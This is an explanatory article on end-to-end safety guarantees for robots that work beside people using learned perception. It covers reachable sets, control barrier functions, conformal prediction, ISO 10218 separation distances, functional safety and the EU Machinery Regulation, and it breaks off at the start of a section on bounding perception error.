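# End-to-end safety guarantees for robots that work among people and rely on learned perception

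## What would an end-to-end safety guarantee for a robot say?

An end-to-end safety guarantee is a claim, backed by proof or by statistics, that the whole robot, from its sensors to its motors, will not injure the people around it under stated conditions. Builders of classical factory robots could mostly do without one because they arranged the production line so that nothing unexpected happened near the machine, and stopped the machine when somebody stepped into a marked zone. A robot that hands parts to a worker or steadies a patient has to keep working with the person inside the zone. It must find the person, estimate where they will go next, choose a motion and carry it out. In current robots, a learned model (a function fitted to data, usually a neural network) often does one or more of these jobs.

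Control theorists have had proofs of safe motion since the 1940s, but most assume that the controller has the true positions and speeds of everything that matters. A camera and a neural network supply estimates, and some are badly wrong.

### The autonomy stack

The autonomy stack is the chain of software that turns a robot's sensor data into motion. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. The robot extracts positions and objects from raw signals, merges them over time into an estimate of its situation, decides what to do, and drives its motors to follow a planned path. Each action changes what the sensors pick up next, so engineers call the cycle a closed loop. Some recent robots use a single learned model to turn images into actions, which makes the stages less distinct, but the robot still has to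 perform all of these functions.

For example, a robot arm and a worker face each other across a workbench, and a stereo camera (two lenses a fixed distance apart) looks down on both. The arm fetches parts, and the worker reaches into the same space to fit them. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) describes a pipeline for almost exactly this case, and errors can enter it at every stage.

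In the first step, perception, a neural network marks 13 of the worker's joints in the left and right images, and triangulation turns each pair of marks into a point in space. Each point is an observation of the state, which includes the wrist's actual position and is hidden from the robot. Small errors in the image become larger errors in depth. With lenses 10 cm apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a one-pixel mismatch on a hand 1.5 m away moves the estimate by about 3 cm. The arm can also block the camera's view of the hand. If the training data contained no reflective gloves, the network may mistake a screwdriver for the wrist of a worker wearing them. Researchers call an input unlike the training data an out-of-distribution input, and a network's ordinary output may not show that it has received one.

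A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds. Even with perfect past poses as input, the model that Thumm and colleagues trained had an average error per joint of 22 mm at 80 milliseconds ahead and 69 mm at 400 milliseconds. These averages don't show how large the error is during unusual movements, which are the dangerous ones, such as when a worker drops a screw and snatches at it.

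The planner then picks a path for the arm that avoids the worker's predicted positions. The path can be unsafe because the prediction is wrong or because the task is badly specified, for instance if the specification doesn't forbid pinning the worker against the table edge. Control, the last stage, drives the motors along the path. The arm can overshoot, or brake more slowly when the gripper holds a heavy part than when it is empty.

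Delay adds its own error because the stages run at different rates and each uses the latest output available. The workbench pipeline takes a median of 66 milliseconds per forecast on a fast desktop computer. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 13 cm in that time.

### Property, conditions, strength

A guarantee has three parts: a property, a set of conditions and a strength.

For the workbench, the property might be that the arm never touches the worker while it is moving. A more permissive property allows gentle contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) requires that, for every robot link and every body part at every moment, either the spaces the two could occupy do not overlap or the link's kinetic energy stays below the injury threshold for that pair.

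The conditions might be one worker at the bench, no body part moving faster than 1.6 m/s, a camera error below 2 cm, a delay below 50 milliseconds, and working brakes. Engineers can test the brakes before the shift starts, but they can't verify in advance that the worker will stay within 1.6 m/s.

Two guarantees can both be described as "proven safe" and still differ greatly in strength. The property "no contact while the arm moves", for example, can be guaranteed in worst-case, per-episode or per-hour form. In worst-case form, contact never happens as long as the conditions hold. In per-episode form, the probability of contact is at most 0.1% in a job drawn at random from those the plant runs. In per-hour form, which machinery safety standards use under the name PFHd, the average probability of contact is at most one in a million per hour of operation. If a job lasts six minutes, the per-episode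 form allows about one contact in 100 hours, or 20 in a working year of 2,000 hours, while the per-hour form allows one in 500 such years.

The worst-case version is not necessarily the strongest. It allows no failures while its conditions hold, but those conditions can be broken. If workers at this bench move a hand faster than 1.6 m/s once a week, the guarantee lapses once a week and covers nothing the robot does in that moment.

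### Reachable sets

Reachable sets are the usual tool for worst-case claims. The reachable set of a system at time t contains every state that the system could be in at that time, given where it may have started and every input and disturbance that the assumptions allow. If the state x changes according to ẋ = f(x, u, w), with inputs u from a set U and disturbances w from a set W, then

X(t) = { χ(t; x₀, u, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, and u(τ) ∈ U, w(τ) ∈ W for all τ up to t }

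where X₀ is the set of possible starting states and χ is the trajectory that follows from one particular choice of start, inputs and disturbances. In general nobody can compute this set exactly, so programs compute a larger set that contains it. The surplus makes the robot stop more often than it needs to, but it does not make the check unsafe. For a person, the relevant quantity is human occupancy, meaning all points in space that the body could fill during a given time interval.

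A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the camera locate the worker's wrist to within 2 cm and with at most 50 milliseconds of delay, let the arm need 200 milliseconds to stop, and let no wrist move faster than 1.6 m/s. When the arm comes to rest, the wrist lies within

0.02 + 1.6 × (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.42 m

of its measured position, and the thickness of the hand comes on top. With a speed bound of 2 m/s, which Thumm and colleagues take from the machinery safety standard ISO 13855, the radius grows to 0.52 m and the volume of the ball nearly doubles.

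Before each control step, SARA shield, the program in the 2024 framework, uses such sets to check one step of the desired motion followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. In the simplest version, the arm takes the step only if its own occupancy and the worker's do not overlap at any time until the arm has stopped. Otherwise it performs the braking manoeuvre that passed the previous check. By induction, an arm that starts at rest therefore always has a verified way to stop. SARA shield is an example of a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to harm.

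### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions lead to another kind of safety filter, one that limits how fast the system may approach danger and does not compute whole future trajectories. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is non-negative exactly where the system is safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: the system stays in the safe set if and only if h never decreases on the set's boundary. The modern condition covers the interior too. At every state, some available control input u must satisfy

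ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and on it not at all. Given some smoothness conditions, a controller that respects the inequality keeps a system that starts safe inside the safe set for good. If noise pushes the system out, the same inequality draws it back.

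At the workbench, let d be the distance between the gripper and the worker's hand, and demand at least 30 cm, so that h = d − 0.3. Choose α(h) = 2h. If the hand rests and the gripper approaches at speed v, then ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.3). The gripper may approach at 1 m/s from 80 cm away and at 0.2 m/s from 40 cm away, and at 30 cm it must stop. When the planner commands 0.5 m/s at 40 cm, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, finds the permitted command closest to the one it received, and passes on 0.2 m/s. (The example lets the motors set speed directly. An arm with inertia needs a more elaborate h.)

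If the hand moves towards the gripper at 0.5 m/s, the condition at 40 cm becomes v ≤ 0.2 − 0.5, so the gripper has to back away at 0.3 m/s or faster. If a wall behind the arm or a weak motor prevents that, h is not a control barrier function for this system, because the definition requires that a suitable input exist at every state. Much of the practical difficulty is in meeting that requirement.

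### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Reachable sets and barrier functions require a limit on the error in the robot's perception. Researchers usually can't derive this limit from a neural network's equations, so they measure it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a way to do this that requires no assumptions about the model and few about the data.

In the split version, engineers train the network on one part of the data and set aside K other cases for calibration. For each calibration case they compute a score, for example the distance between the predicted and the true wrist position. They sort the scores and take the p-th smallest as the threshold C, where

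p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and δ is the failure probability that they are willing to accept; the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 calibration cases and 95% coverage, (1,000 + 1) × 0.95 = 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score. If that score is 6 cm, a ball of radius 6 cm around the next prediction contains the true wrist with a probability of at least 95%. The reason is a counting argument. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks among itself and the calibration scores, so it falls at or below the 951st with probability 951/1,001.

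*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that conformal prediction needs at least (1 − δ)/δ cases to guarantee a failure probability of at most δ. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the method gives no useful guarantee. The minimum is 19 cases for 95% coverage, 9,999 for 99.99%, and 999,999 for a failure probability of one in a million.

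The 95% is also an average over both possible calibration sets and situations. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage varies from one calibration set to another around 95%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. An engineer who wants 99% confidence that a particular set gives at least 95% coverage can use a corrected formula. The simplest variant that Lindemann and colleagues give raises the threshold from the 951st smallest score to the 999th. Across situations, coverage could be 98.5% in the nine-tenths of cases where the worker moves calmly and 63.5% in the tenth with sudden reaches, which are the ones that hurt people, and still be 95% overall. No method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

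All of this depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but the cases a robot meets during a working day often are not. Low afternoon sun, a new worker with a different build or a change in the arm's own program can each make a new case unlike the calibration cases. Neighbouring moments of one video are also a problem because they are nearly identical. In the data of Thumm and colleagues, consecutive forecasts share 49 of their 50 input poses, so the team reduced the effective size of its test set when it calculated confidence limits. Variants of the method relax exchangeability. One requires a known limit on how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. Another needs no such limit but guarantees the right coverage only as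 a long-run average, so it guarantees little about the first day.

### Why a guarantee for a component is not one for the robot

A barrier-function filter with a correct proof can still let the gripper move too fast, because the proof assumes that the filter receives the true state. If the hand is 40 cm away and the camera's estimate is 50 cm, the filter in the example above permits 0.4 m/s, twice the safe speed. SARA shield has a milder form of this dependence, since its proof assumes that measurement error and delay are bounded. Someone has to establish those bounds for the actual camera and network, and conformal prediction gives bounds that hold with some probability, while the proof requires bounds that always hold.

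The probabilities of a miss then add up. Thumm and colleagues calibrate a separate ball for each of 13 joints at each of 10 future moments, with 99.99% coverage apiece. Because any of the 130 balls could miss, the guaranteed coverage for the forecast as a whole is only 98.7%. A single threshold that covers the whole forecast at once fixes this, but in their tests it raised the median volume of the sets from 0.09 to 0.41 cubic metres. Misses also accumulate over time. At 25 forecasts a second, a 0.01% miss rate for just one joint at one future moment means nine misses an hour on average.

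A missed forecast can hurt someone only if the arm is also in the place that the worker's hand unexpectedly reached. To get a figure for the robot, Thumm and colleagues therefore multiply the probability of a missed forecast by the probability that such a miss leads to a contact the safety check had ruled out. A component meeting its guarantee is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for the robot to be safe, so a certifier cannot infer the robot's safety from the component's guarantee alone.

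The closed loop causes a subtler problem, because using a sound component can make its test results out of date. Suppose engineers calibrate the camera while the arm moves cautiously, and find small errors. The resulting small error sets let the planner move the arm closer to the worker, where it blocks the camera's view of the hands more often, so the errors grow. Lindemann and colleagues make the general point that once the control inputs depend on the calibrated error sets, the data no longer come from the distribution used for calibration, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

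An end-to-end guarantee also has to account for the worker, whose behaviour engineers do not design. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) calls it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system, partly because people vary and partly because people and machines affect each other. Engineers can still use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove that the robot behaves correctly provided the person's behaviour meets a written specification. The paper lists writing such specifications among the field's unsolved problems. It also notes that people cut corners as they grow used to a machine, so a specification that fits at first may no longer fit after several weeks. Researchers have not settled on one way to model the person either, and each way puts a different condition into the guarantee. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis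 for robot planning and control* (2026) describes some researchers who treat people as a source of uncertainty, some who plan against them as worst-case adversaries and some who model them as collaborators.

### Where the question comes from

Glen Chou, now at Georgia Tech, asked in the 2022 dissertation *Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control* how robots can measure and withstand the errors of learned components throughout the loop, so that the system as a whole stays safe and completes its task. Chou's research statement, *Safely Integrating Perception, Planning, and Control for Robust Learning-Based Robot Autonomy*, explains that the whole system matters because the connections inside the loop make errors propagate and accumulate. In the first results it describes, Chou bounded the errors of learned models near their training data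 and had the planner stay where the bounds were small. The demonstrations included a simulated car that steered by camera images and a simulated rope. Chou left real images to future work.

In the talk *Toward Safe Learning-based Autonomy with Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control*, Chou (2023) called unified guarantees for systems with learned parts "an urgent open problem". *Toward End-to-end Reliable Robot Learning for Autonomy and Interaction* (Chou, 2024) listed human-robot collaboration among the open challenges. In a 2025 talk of the same title, Chou's outlook shifted to pre-trained models and adversarial attacks on perception.

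Lindemann and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their survey, which approaches the problem statistically. They report initial progress on controllers that allow for perception error, but call the design of controllers with end-to-end safety guarantees "a challenging and open problem". One obstacle they name is that existing methods need calibration data labelled with the true state, which is hard to measure outside a laboratory or simulator. They also call for methods that bound perception error and prediction error jointly. At the workbench, that would mean a single set, valid while the arm moves, that accounts for both the camera's error in locating the worker's hand and where the hand is about to go.

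## How are robots certified to work near people today?

Factories already run robots beside people without an end-to-end guarantee for the autonomy stack. They can because the company that builds the production cell adds a few simple safety functions, such as a stop linked to a laser scanner, that override everything else. A certifier can examine those functions and largely ignore the planning software, since the arm has to stop in time whatever the planner commands.

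### ISO 10218 and its three collaborative modes

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The current edition came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 is for manufacturers of robot arms, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that combine an arm with a gripper, fixtures, sensors and a program to make a working cell.

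*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the new edition of the standard with the 2011 edition. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside an arm depends on the whole application. An arm may pass when it hands over rubber seals but would fail with a blade in its gripper.

An integrator certifying the workbench would begin with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. Part 2 lists 22 kinds of task to consider, from commissioning and software integration to disposal, up from ten in 2011. The integrator then picks a protective measure for each hazard, tests it, and records in the handbook the reliability rating and response time of every safety function. The result is "certified" only in a loose sense, because under the EU law in force in 2026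 the integrator usually signs the declaration of conformity without any outside inspection. Independent test houses do certify components such as scanners and safety controllers.

The standard covers industrial sites only. ISO (2025) excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that the public can approach from Part 2, along with the hazards that arise when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Legged and service robots therefore need other standards.

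The 2025 edition also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on human-robot collaboration that integrators had read alongside the main standard. Three modes of collaboration come from that specification. In hand-guided control, the worker steers the arm by a handle, and the arm moves only while the worker holds the control. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between the worker and the arm, and the arm slows or stops so that it never reaches the worker while moving.

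Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below pain or injury limits. The standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the arm clamps a body part that cannot recoil, from transient contact, in which the body part can move away after the blow. An annex gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, and the integrator has to measure the actual forces and pressures with a special device. (Some research controllers limit the energy of a contact instead.)

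This last mode works even if the robot cannot detect where the worker is, but the arm must move slowly and have rounded edges, and the gripper must not hold anything sharp. For faster work, Hartmann and colleagues expect speed and separation monitoring to remain the better choice in many cases. That mode depends on perception, so it is the one in which a learned camera system would have to be shown to be reliable.

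### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest human-robot distance at which the robot can still stop in time. ISO/TS 15066 introduced the formula for robots, and it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, write it as

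S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The terms come from the case where the worker reaches for the gripper as it moves towards them. The arm continues its motion for a reaction time T_r while the sensor registers the hand and the controller issues the stop. Braking takes a further time T_s.

The worker's hand keeps approaching at speed v_h before and during braking, so it covers S_h = v_h (T_r + T_s), which is usually the largest term. The arm moves at its full speed v_r until the brakes act, covering S_r = v_r T_r. If it then decelerates evenly, its average speed while braking is half of v_r, so it covers S_s = ½ v_r T_s.

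The other terms allow for sensor errors. The intrusion distance C is how far a body part can enter the monitored space before the sensor detects it, since a coarse-resolution sensor may detect a forearm but miss the fingers in front of it. Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

Zhang and colleagues worked with UR5 arms, a common mid-sized model, at a table where people and robots placed small blocks on a grid. They assumed a robot speed of 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 80 milliseconds, a stopping time of 150 milliseconds, an intrusion distance of 8 cm and 2 cm for each of the two uncertainties. They assumed the hand would move at no more than 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. The table gives the result in millimetres, followed by the same calculation at 1.6 m/s and then with 100 milliseconds of extra camera processing.

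| Term | Hand at 0.8 m/s | Hand at 1.6 m/s | 1.6 m/s and 100 ms extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human travel, S_h | 184 | 368 | 528 |
| Robot travel during reaction, S_r | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Robot braking, S_s | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Intrusion distance, C | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Position uncertainties, Z_d + Z_r | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Protective separation distance** | **350.5** | **534.5** | **724.5** |

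The distance more than doubles, from 0.35 m to 0.72 m, with the same arm and brakes. At 1.6 m/s, every extra 100 milliseconds adds 19 cm. At the hand speed of 2 m/s that Thumm and colleagues use, the distance in the last column would be 0.86 m. A worker standing at a bench rarely keeps both hands that far from the gripper, so the arm would be stopped for much of the shift.

Slowing the arm reduces the required separation only up to a point. Even if the arm moves slowly enough to stop at once, a person's hand moving at 1.6 m/s still travels during the reaction time, and the intrusion and uncertainty terms remain. The minimum separation is therefore 25 cm with the original reaction time and 41 cm with the extra delay.

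The extra delay is realistic for this experiment because the camera software delivered a new hand position ten times a second. A hand that started to move just after one reading could travel for almost 100 milliseconds before the next. The 80 milliseconds in the formula are the controller's reaction time. The 0.35 m distance, which the paper calls conservative, looks too short for a system that tracks the worker only through this camera.

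The arms did not keep to 0.35 m either. Zhang and colleagues steered them with simulated springs that push the arm away from a hand. In trials lasting a little over a minute, the arm was too close for an average of 4.6 seconds with the weakest springs and 0.5 seconds with the strongest. This showed, as the team intended, that tuning can bring a controller closer to the rule, but a certified safety function would have to guarantee that the arm never moves inside the protective distance.

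### Functional safety: will the stop work?

The formula assumes that the stop function works. Functional safety is the discipline that deals with the chance that it fails. For machinery, the usual standard is ISO 13849-1, which rates each safety function by its PFHd, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect people, such as when a relay welds shut and can no longer cut power to the motor. A relay that fails open stops production but doesn't count as a dangerous failure.

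| Performance level | PFHd | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

ISO 13849-1 bases the required performance level on how severe the possible injury is, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they have a chance of avoiding it. An industrial arm can break bones, and the worker is beside it all day, but a person who sees it coming can often step back, so the required level is d. If the worker had no realistic chance to escape, it would be e.

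ISO 10218 settles the matter for most robots in advance. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 requires level d for robots in Class II and only level b for those in Class I. To be in Class I, a robot must have a manipulator of at most 10 kg, exert no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 mm/s. The 2011 edition asked for d across the board. (The standard also accepts ratings under IEC 62061, a parallel system in which the equivalent of d is called SIL 2.)

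A single good component does not reach level d. Take a stop relay with a mean time to dangerous failure of 30 years. That is 262,800 hours, so the failure rate is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is level b. To improve on this, designers use redundancy and self-tests, and ISO 13849-1 sorts the resulting structures into categories:

- Categories B and 1 have one channel and no self-test, and a single fault can disable the function. Category 1 requires well-tried components.
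- Category 2 has one channel and a test at suitable intervals. The function can be lost between tests.
- Category 3 keeps working after any single fault, typically because it has two channels. It detects some faults but not all, so several undetected ones can add up to a failure.
- Category 4 also survives single faults, and it either detects them in time or tolerates their accumulation.

Builders commonly reach level d with category 3. In the workbench cell, two relays in series could each cut the motor's power, and a controller would check after every stop that both had opened. If one had welded shut, the other would still stop the arm, and the controller would prevent it from restarting. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such checks detect. At 90% coverage, the rate of undetected dangerous failures in each relay falls from 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

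Two channels help only if they fail separately. Heat in the cabinet or a voltage spike can destroy both relays together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. ISO 13849-1 has a 100-point checklist of measures against such failures, including separate wiring, different technologies in the two channels and protection against electrical interference. A design with redundant channels needs at least 65 points. If 2% of the relay failures above affect both channels at once, those failures alone contribute 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, three quarters of the total that level e allows.

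These calculations cover parts that break at known rates, but a programming error has no such rate because it is present from the start and shows up whenever the triggering input arrives. ISO 13849-1 sets rules for developing software, such as written specifications, reviews and tests. Those rules depend on someone being able to specify what the software should do for each input and then check that it does.

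### The separation rule as a control barrier function

Even with reliable hardware, the separation rule wastes a lot of time because it normally assumes that the person is heading straight for the robot at a fixed speed, including when they are standing still or walking away. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of that time by turning the rule into a control barrier function.

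Their starting point is the usual rule solved for the robot's speed. With a reaction time T_r, a deceleration a, a minimum distance C, a current distance d and a human speed v_h, the fastest permitted approach is

v_max = √( v_h² + (a T_r)² + 2a (d − C) ) − a T_r − v_h

The experiment used a robot reaction time of 150 milliseconds, a braking deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a fixed margin of 25 cm and a human speed of 1.6 m/s. With these values, an arm one metre from a person may approach at up to 0.56 m/s, and it has to stand still when the person is closer than 49 cm.

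In the new version, the controller measures the person's speed and acceleration and assumes that the acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes. It then calculates d_min, the smallest distance between the arm and the person during an emergency stop begun at that moment. The barrier function is h = d_min − C, where C is 25 cm, so h is non-negative as long as an emergency stop would keep the arm at least that far from the person. The controller recalculates its command 500 times a second to keep h from falling too fast. It may slow the arm and may also bend its path within a fixed tolerance.

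In a simulation with recorded human movements, the arm completed 789 laps of a pick-and-place task in 15,000 seconds, while an arm that followed the usual rule completed 41. Without the limit on detours, the arm completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of its target points, compared with 93% with the limit.

In a test with a real UR10e arm, h became negative when a person moved quickly towards the robot, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety". In some of those moments the arm was still moving towards the person because it could not reverse fast enough. The person had changed speed faster than the constant-acceleration assumption allowed, so no available command could keep h above zero. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing C, which would reduce productivity somewhat.

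Relying on measured speed and acceleration also complicates functional safety. The usual rule uses a constant, 1.6 m/s, which cannot fail. Once the controller uses measurements instead, the camera and the software that produce them become part of the safety function and need a performance level of their own. The same applies to the optimisation program, which missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour. The controller repeats its previous command when this happens, and a certifier would want to know whether that can ever be dangerous.

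### What a learned camera breaks

This kind of certification depends on simple sensors, a known maximum speed at which people move, and a robot that can stop without causing harm. With a learned camera system, the sensing is no longer simple and the assumed maximum speed is harder to rely on, though stopping is still harmless.

A safety laser scanner sends out pulses of light and times their reflections. It triggers on anything large enough in its field, whether a worker, a trolley or a cardboard box, so nobody has to define what a person looks like. Engineers can list the ways it can fail, such as a dead laser, a dirty window or a stuck output, and add a self-test for each.

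Cameras can also be certified as protective devices. Parma and colleagues say that IEC TS 61496-4-3, a 2022 specification for vision-based protective devices, brought certified human-tracking products to market. A stereo device that measures distances and reacts to any object in a given volume can use much of the same logic as a scanner. Certification becomes harder when safety depends on a trained network recognising a person.

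The network at the workbench can misplace a gloved wrist by 30 cm while every electronic part works perfectly. PFHd does not include this error when it is calculated from component failure rates. Diagnostic coverage doesn't help much either, because the self-tests pass and there is no correct answer to compare with the output. A second camera running the same network is likely to make the same mistake, so the share of failures with a common cause could be close to 100%, whereas relay designers plan for a few percent. A second sensor that works on different physics is more promising. Parma and colleagues used a radar-camera unit to cross-check the worker's position, but they did not report how often both sensors were wrong at the same time.

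The separation formula has the same gap. Z_d must be large enough to cover the actual position error. A scanner's manufacturer can state a tolerance, but for a neural network engineers have average errors on test data and statistical bounds that hold only for similar data.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj et al., 2026) takes the walking speed of 1.6 m/s from ISO 13855 as its worst-case human speed. This speed does not depend on the sensor, so the integrator of a camera-based cell could use it too. But if the camera tracks people, designers have an incentive to replace the constant with a predicted speed, because that makes the cell more productive. The safety guarantee then depends on the prediction as well.

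A bench-mounted arm can brake and hold its position, so a false alarm only wastes time. This is why its scanner is allowed to react to cardboard boxes as well as people. A robot that is supporting a patient or balancing on two legs can't be assumed to stop safely, whatever sensors it has.

Bajrami and colleagues show how integrators can use learned perception without certifying it. In two working factory cells, a laser scanner monitors the area around the robot. The arm runs at full speed when the area is clear, slows as a person comes closer, and stops when they enter the protective field. For several shifts, the team also used a camera and a pose-estimation network to record where people stood and walked. From these records, a program calculated how often each possible field size would have stopped the robot, and the top speed the separation formula would allow at that size.

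A larger scanner field lets the robot move faster, but more passers-by trigger it. For one cell, the program recommended shrinking the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. The camera never controls the robot. A safety engineer reviews the recommendation, and the scanner enforces the approved field. If the network miscounts people, the factory gets a less productive field, but every candidate field still satisfies the separation formula. The participating companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise.

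Even so, the team could not recruit a third company. Firms worried about data protection and were reluctant to reopen a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test. In a survey of German integrators that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a robot cell already in operation.

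### European law from 2027

The legal basis for certification in the EU will change on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. According to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a guide from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), there is no transitional period, so manufacturers must use the old rules up to 19 January and the new ones from the following day.

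Manufacturers of six kinds of product may no longer assess them without an independent body, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. A learned camera that decides when the workbench arm must stop is an obvious candidate for this requirement.

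Whether the workbench network falls under the rule depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". Cristal Standards' *Distribution Warehouse With Automated Guided Vehicles And Robots Working On Conveyor Belt* (2025) points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition, and argues that the term covers much more than many engineers would assume. It could cover only systems that go on learning after delivery, which would exclude the workbench network because its parameters stay fixed, or it could cover any behaviour that comes from training. Until the authorities or the courts settle the point, a cautious manufacturer would plan for an outside assessment.

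Annex III of the Regulation requires that the control system of a self-evolving machine not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. The system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to produce a year's worth if an authority asks. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The risk assessment must also consider how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve after sale. None of these provisions limits how often the system may fail to detect a person or prescribes a way to test a neural network, so the assessor has to find criteria elsewhere.

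Until mid-2026, such a machine was also subject to the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. As a result, only a few of the Act's provisions still apply directly to machinery.

The European Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules start for other regulated products. For about a year and a half, learned safety components will therefore be subject to the Machinery Regulation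 without these additions. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, but those standards are delayed, which the Omnibus gives as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. According to its recitals, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users, automate tasks or improve performance do not qualify, even if they are built into a regulated machine. The camera of Bajrami and colleagues, which advises an engineer on productivity, would probably fall outside the definition, as would a network that plans the arm's path while a certified scanner triggers the stop. If the same network is also used to determine whether the worker is far enough away for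 the arm to keep moving, and nothing else checks the distance, it performs a safety function.

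## Can the error of a learned perception system be bounded?

Engineers can check a braking routine against a written requirement, such as cutting motor power within 50 milliseconds of a stop signal. For a neural network that detects people in camera images, the requirement would have to specify which images contain a person and where that person is, and nobody knows how to write that down. Researchers therefore try to bound how far the network's output can be from the truth. They have succeeded in several narrow cases, few of which involve people.

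### The specification problem

A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 921,600 numbers between 0 and 255. Every such list is technically an image, as *CAMUS* (2019) points out, but few of them make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. *Generate and Verify* (2020) calls it impossible to state the property "this network classifies pedestrians correctly" in a form that verification software can analyse.

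Such software can still prove weaker properties. For a particular photo of the worker, it might prove that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel will make the network miss the hand. The proof covers only near-copies of that photo, which a person must first label. The size of the network is another obstacle. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that turns camera images into waypoints, and noted that such networks can have millions of neurons.

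One way around the problem is to use a stand-in for the specification. *CAMUS* proposes a simulator, so that a pedestrian is defined as whatever the simulator draws when its settings include one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a second trained network, which a regulator or a test house such as Germany's TÜV could supply as a reference. Verification then shows that the workbench network agrees with the stand-in. If neither network has ever processed a reflective glove, the two can agree and both be wrong.

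### Position errors and missed people

A perception network can make a position error, such as placing a worker's wrist 43 cm from the gripper when it is 40 cm away. It can also miss the worker entirely, which lets the arm run at full speed, or mistake a coat on a hook for a person, which stops the arm unnecessarily. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) also includes wrong labels, such as a pedestrian reported as a car.

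Most of the theory covers only position errors. Researchers model the network's output as the true value plus an error term, then try to bound that term. If the bound is 5 cm, the planner can keep 5 cm more distance. But if the network misses a worker, there is no output for the error term to describe, and extra margin around the objects it did detect will not make up for the miss. Many proofs also assume that the output changes gradually, but a detector can stop reporting a person when a sleeve moves by a few pixels.

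### Bounds near the training data

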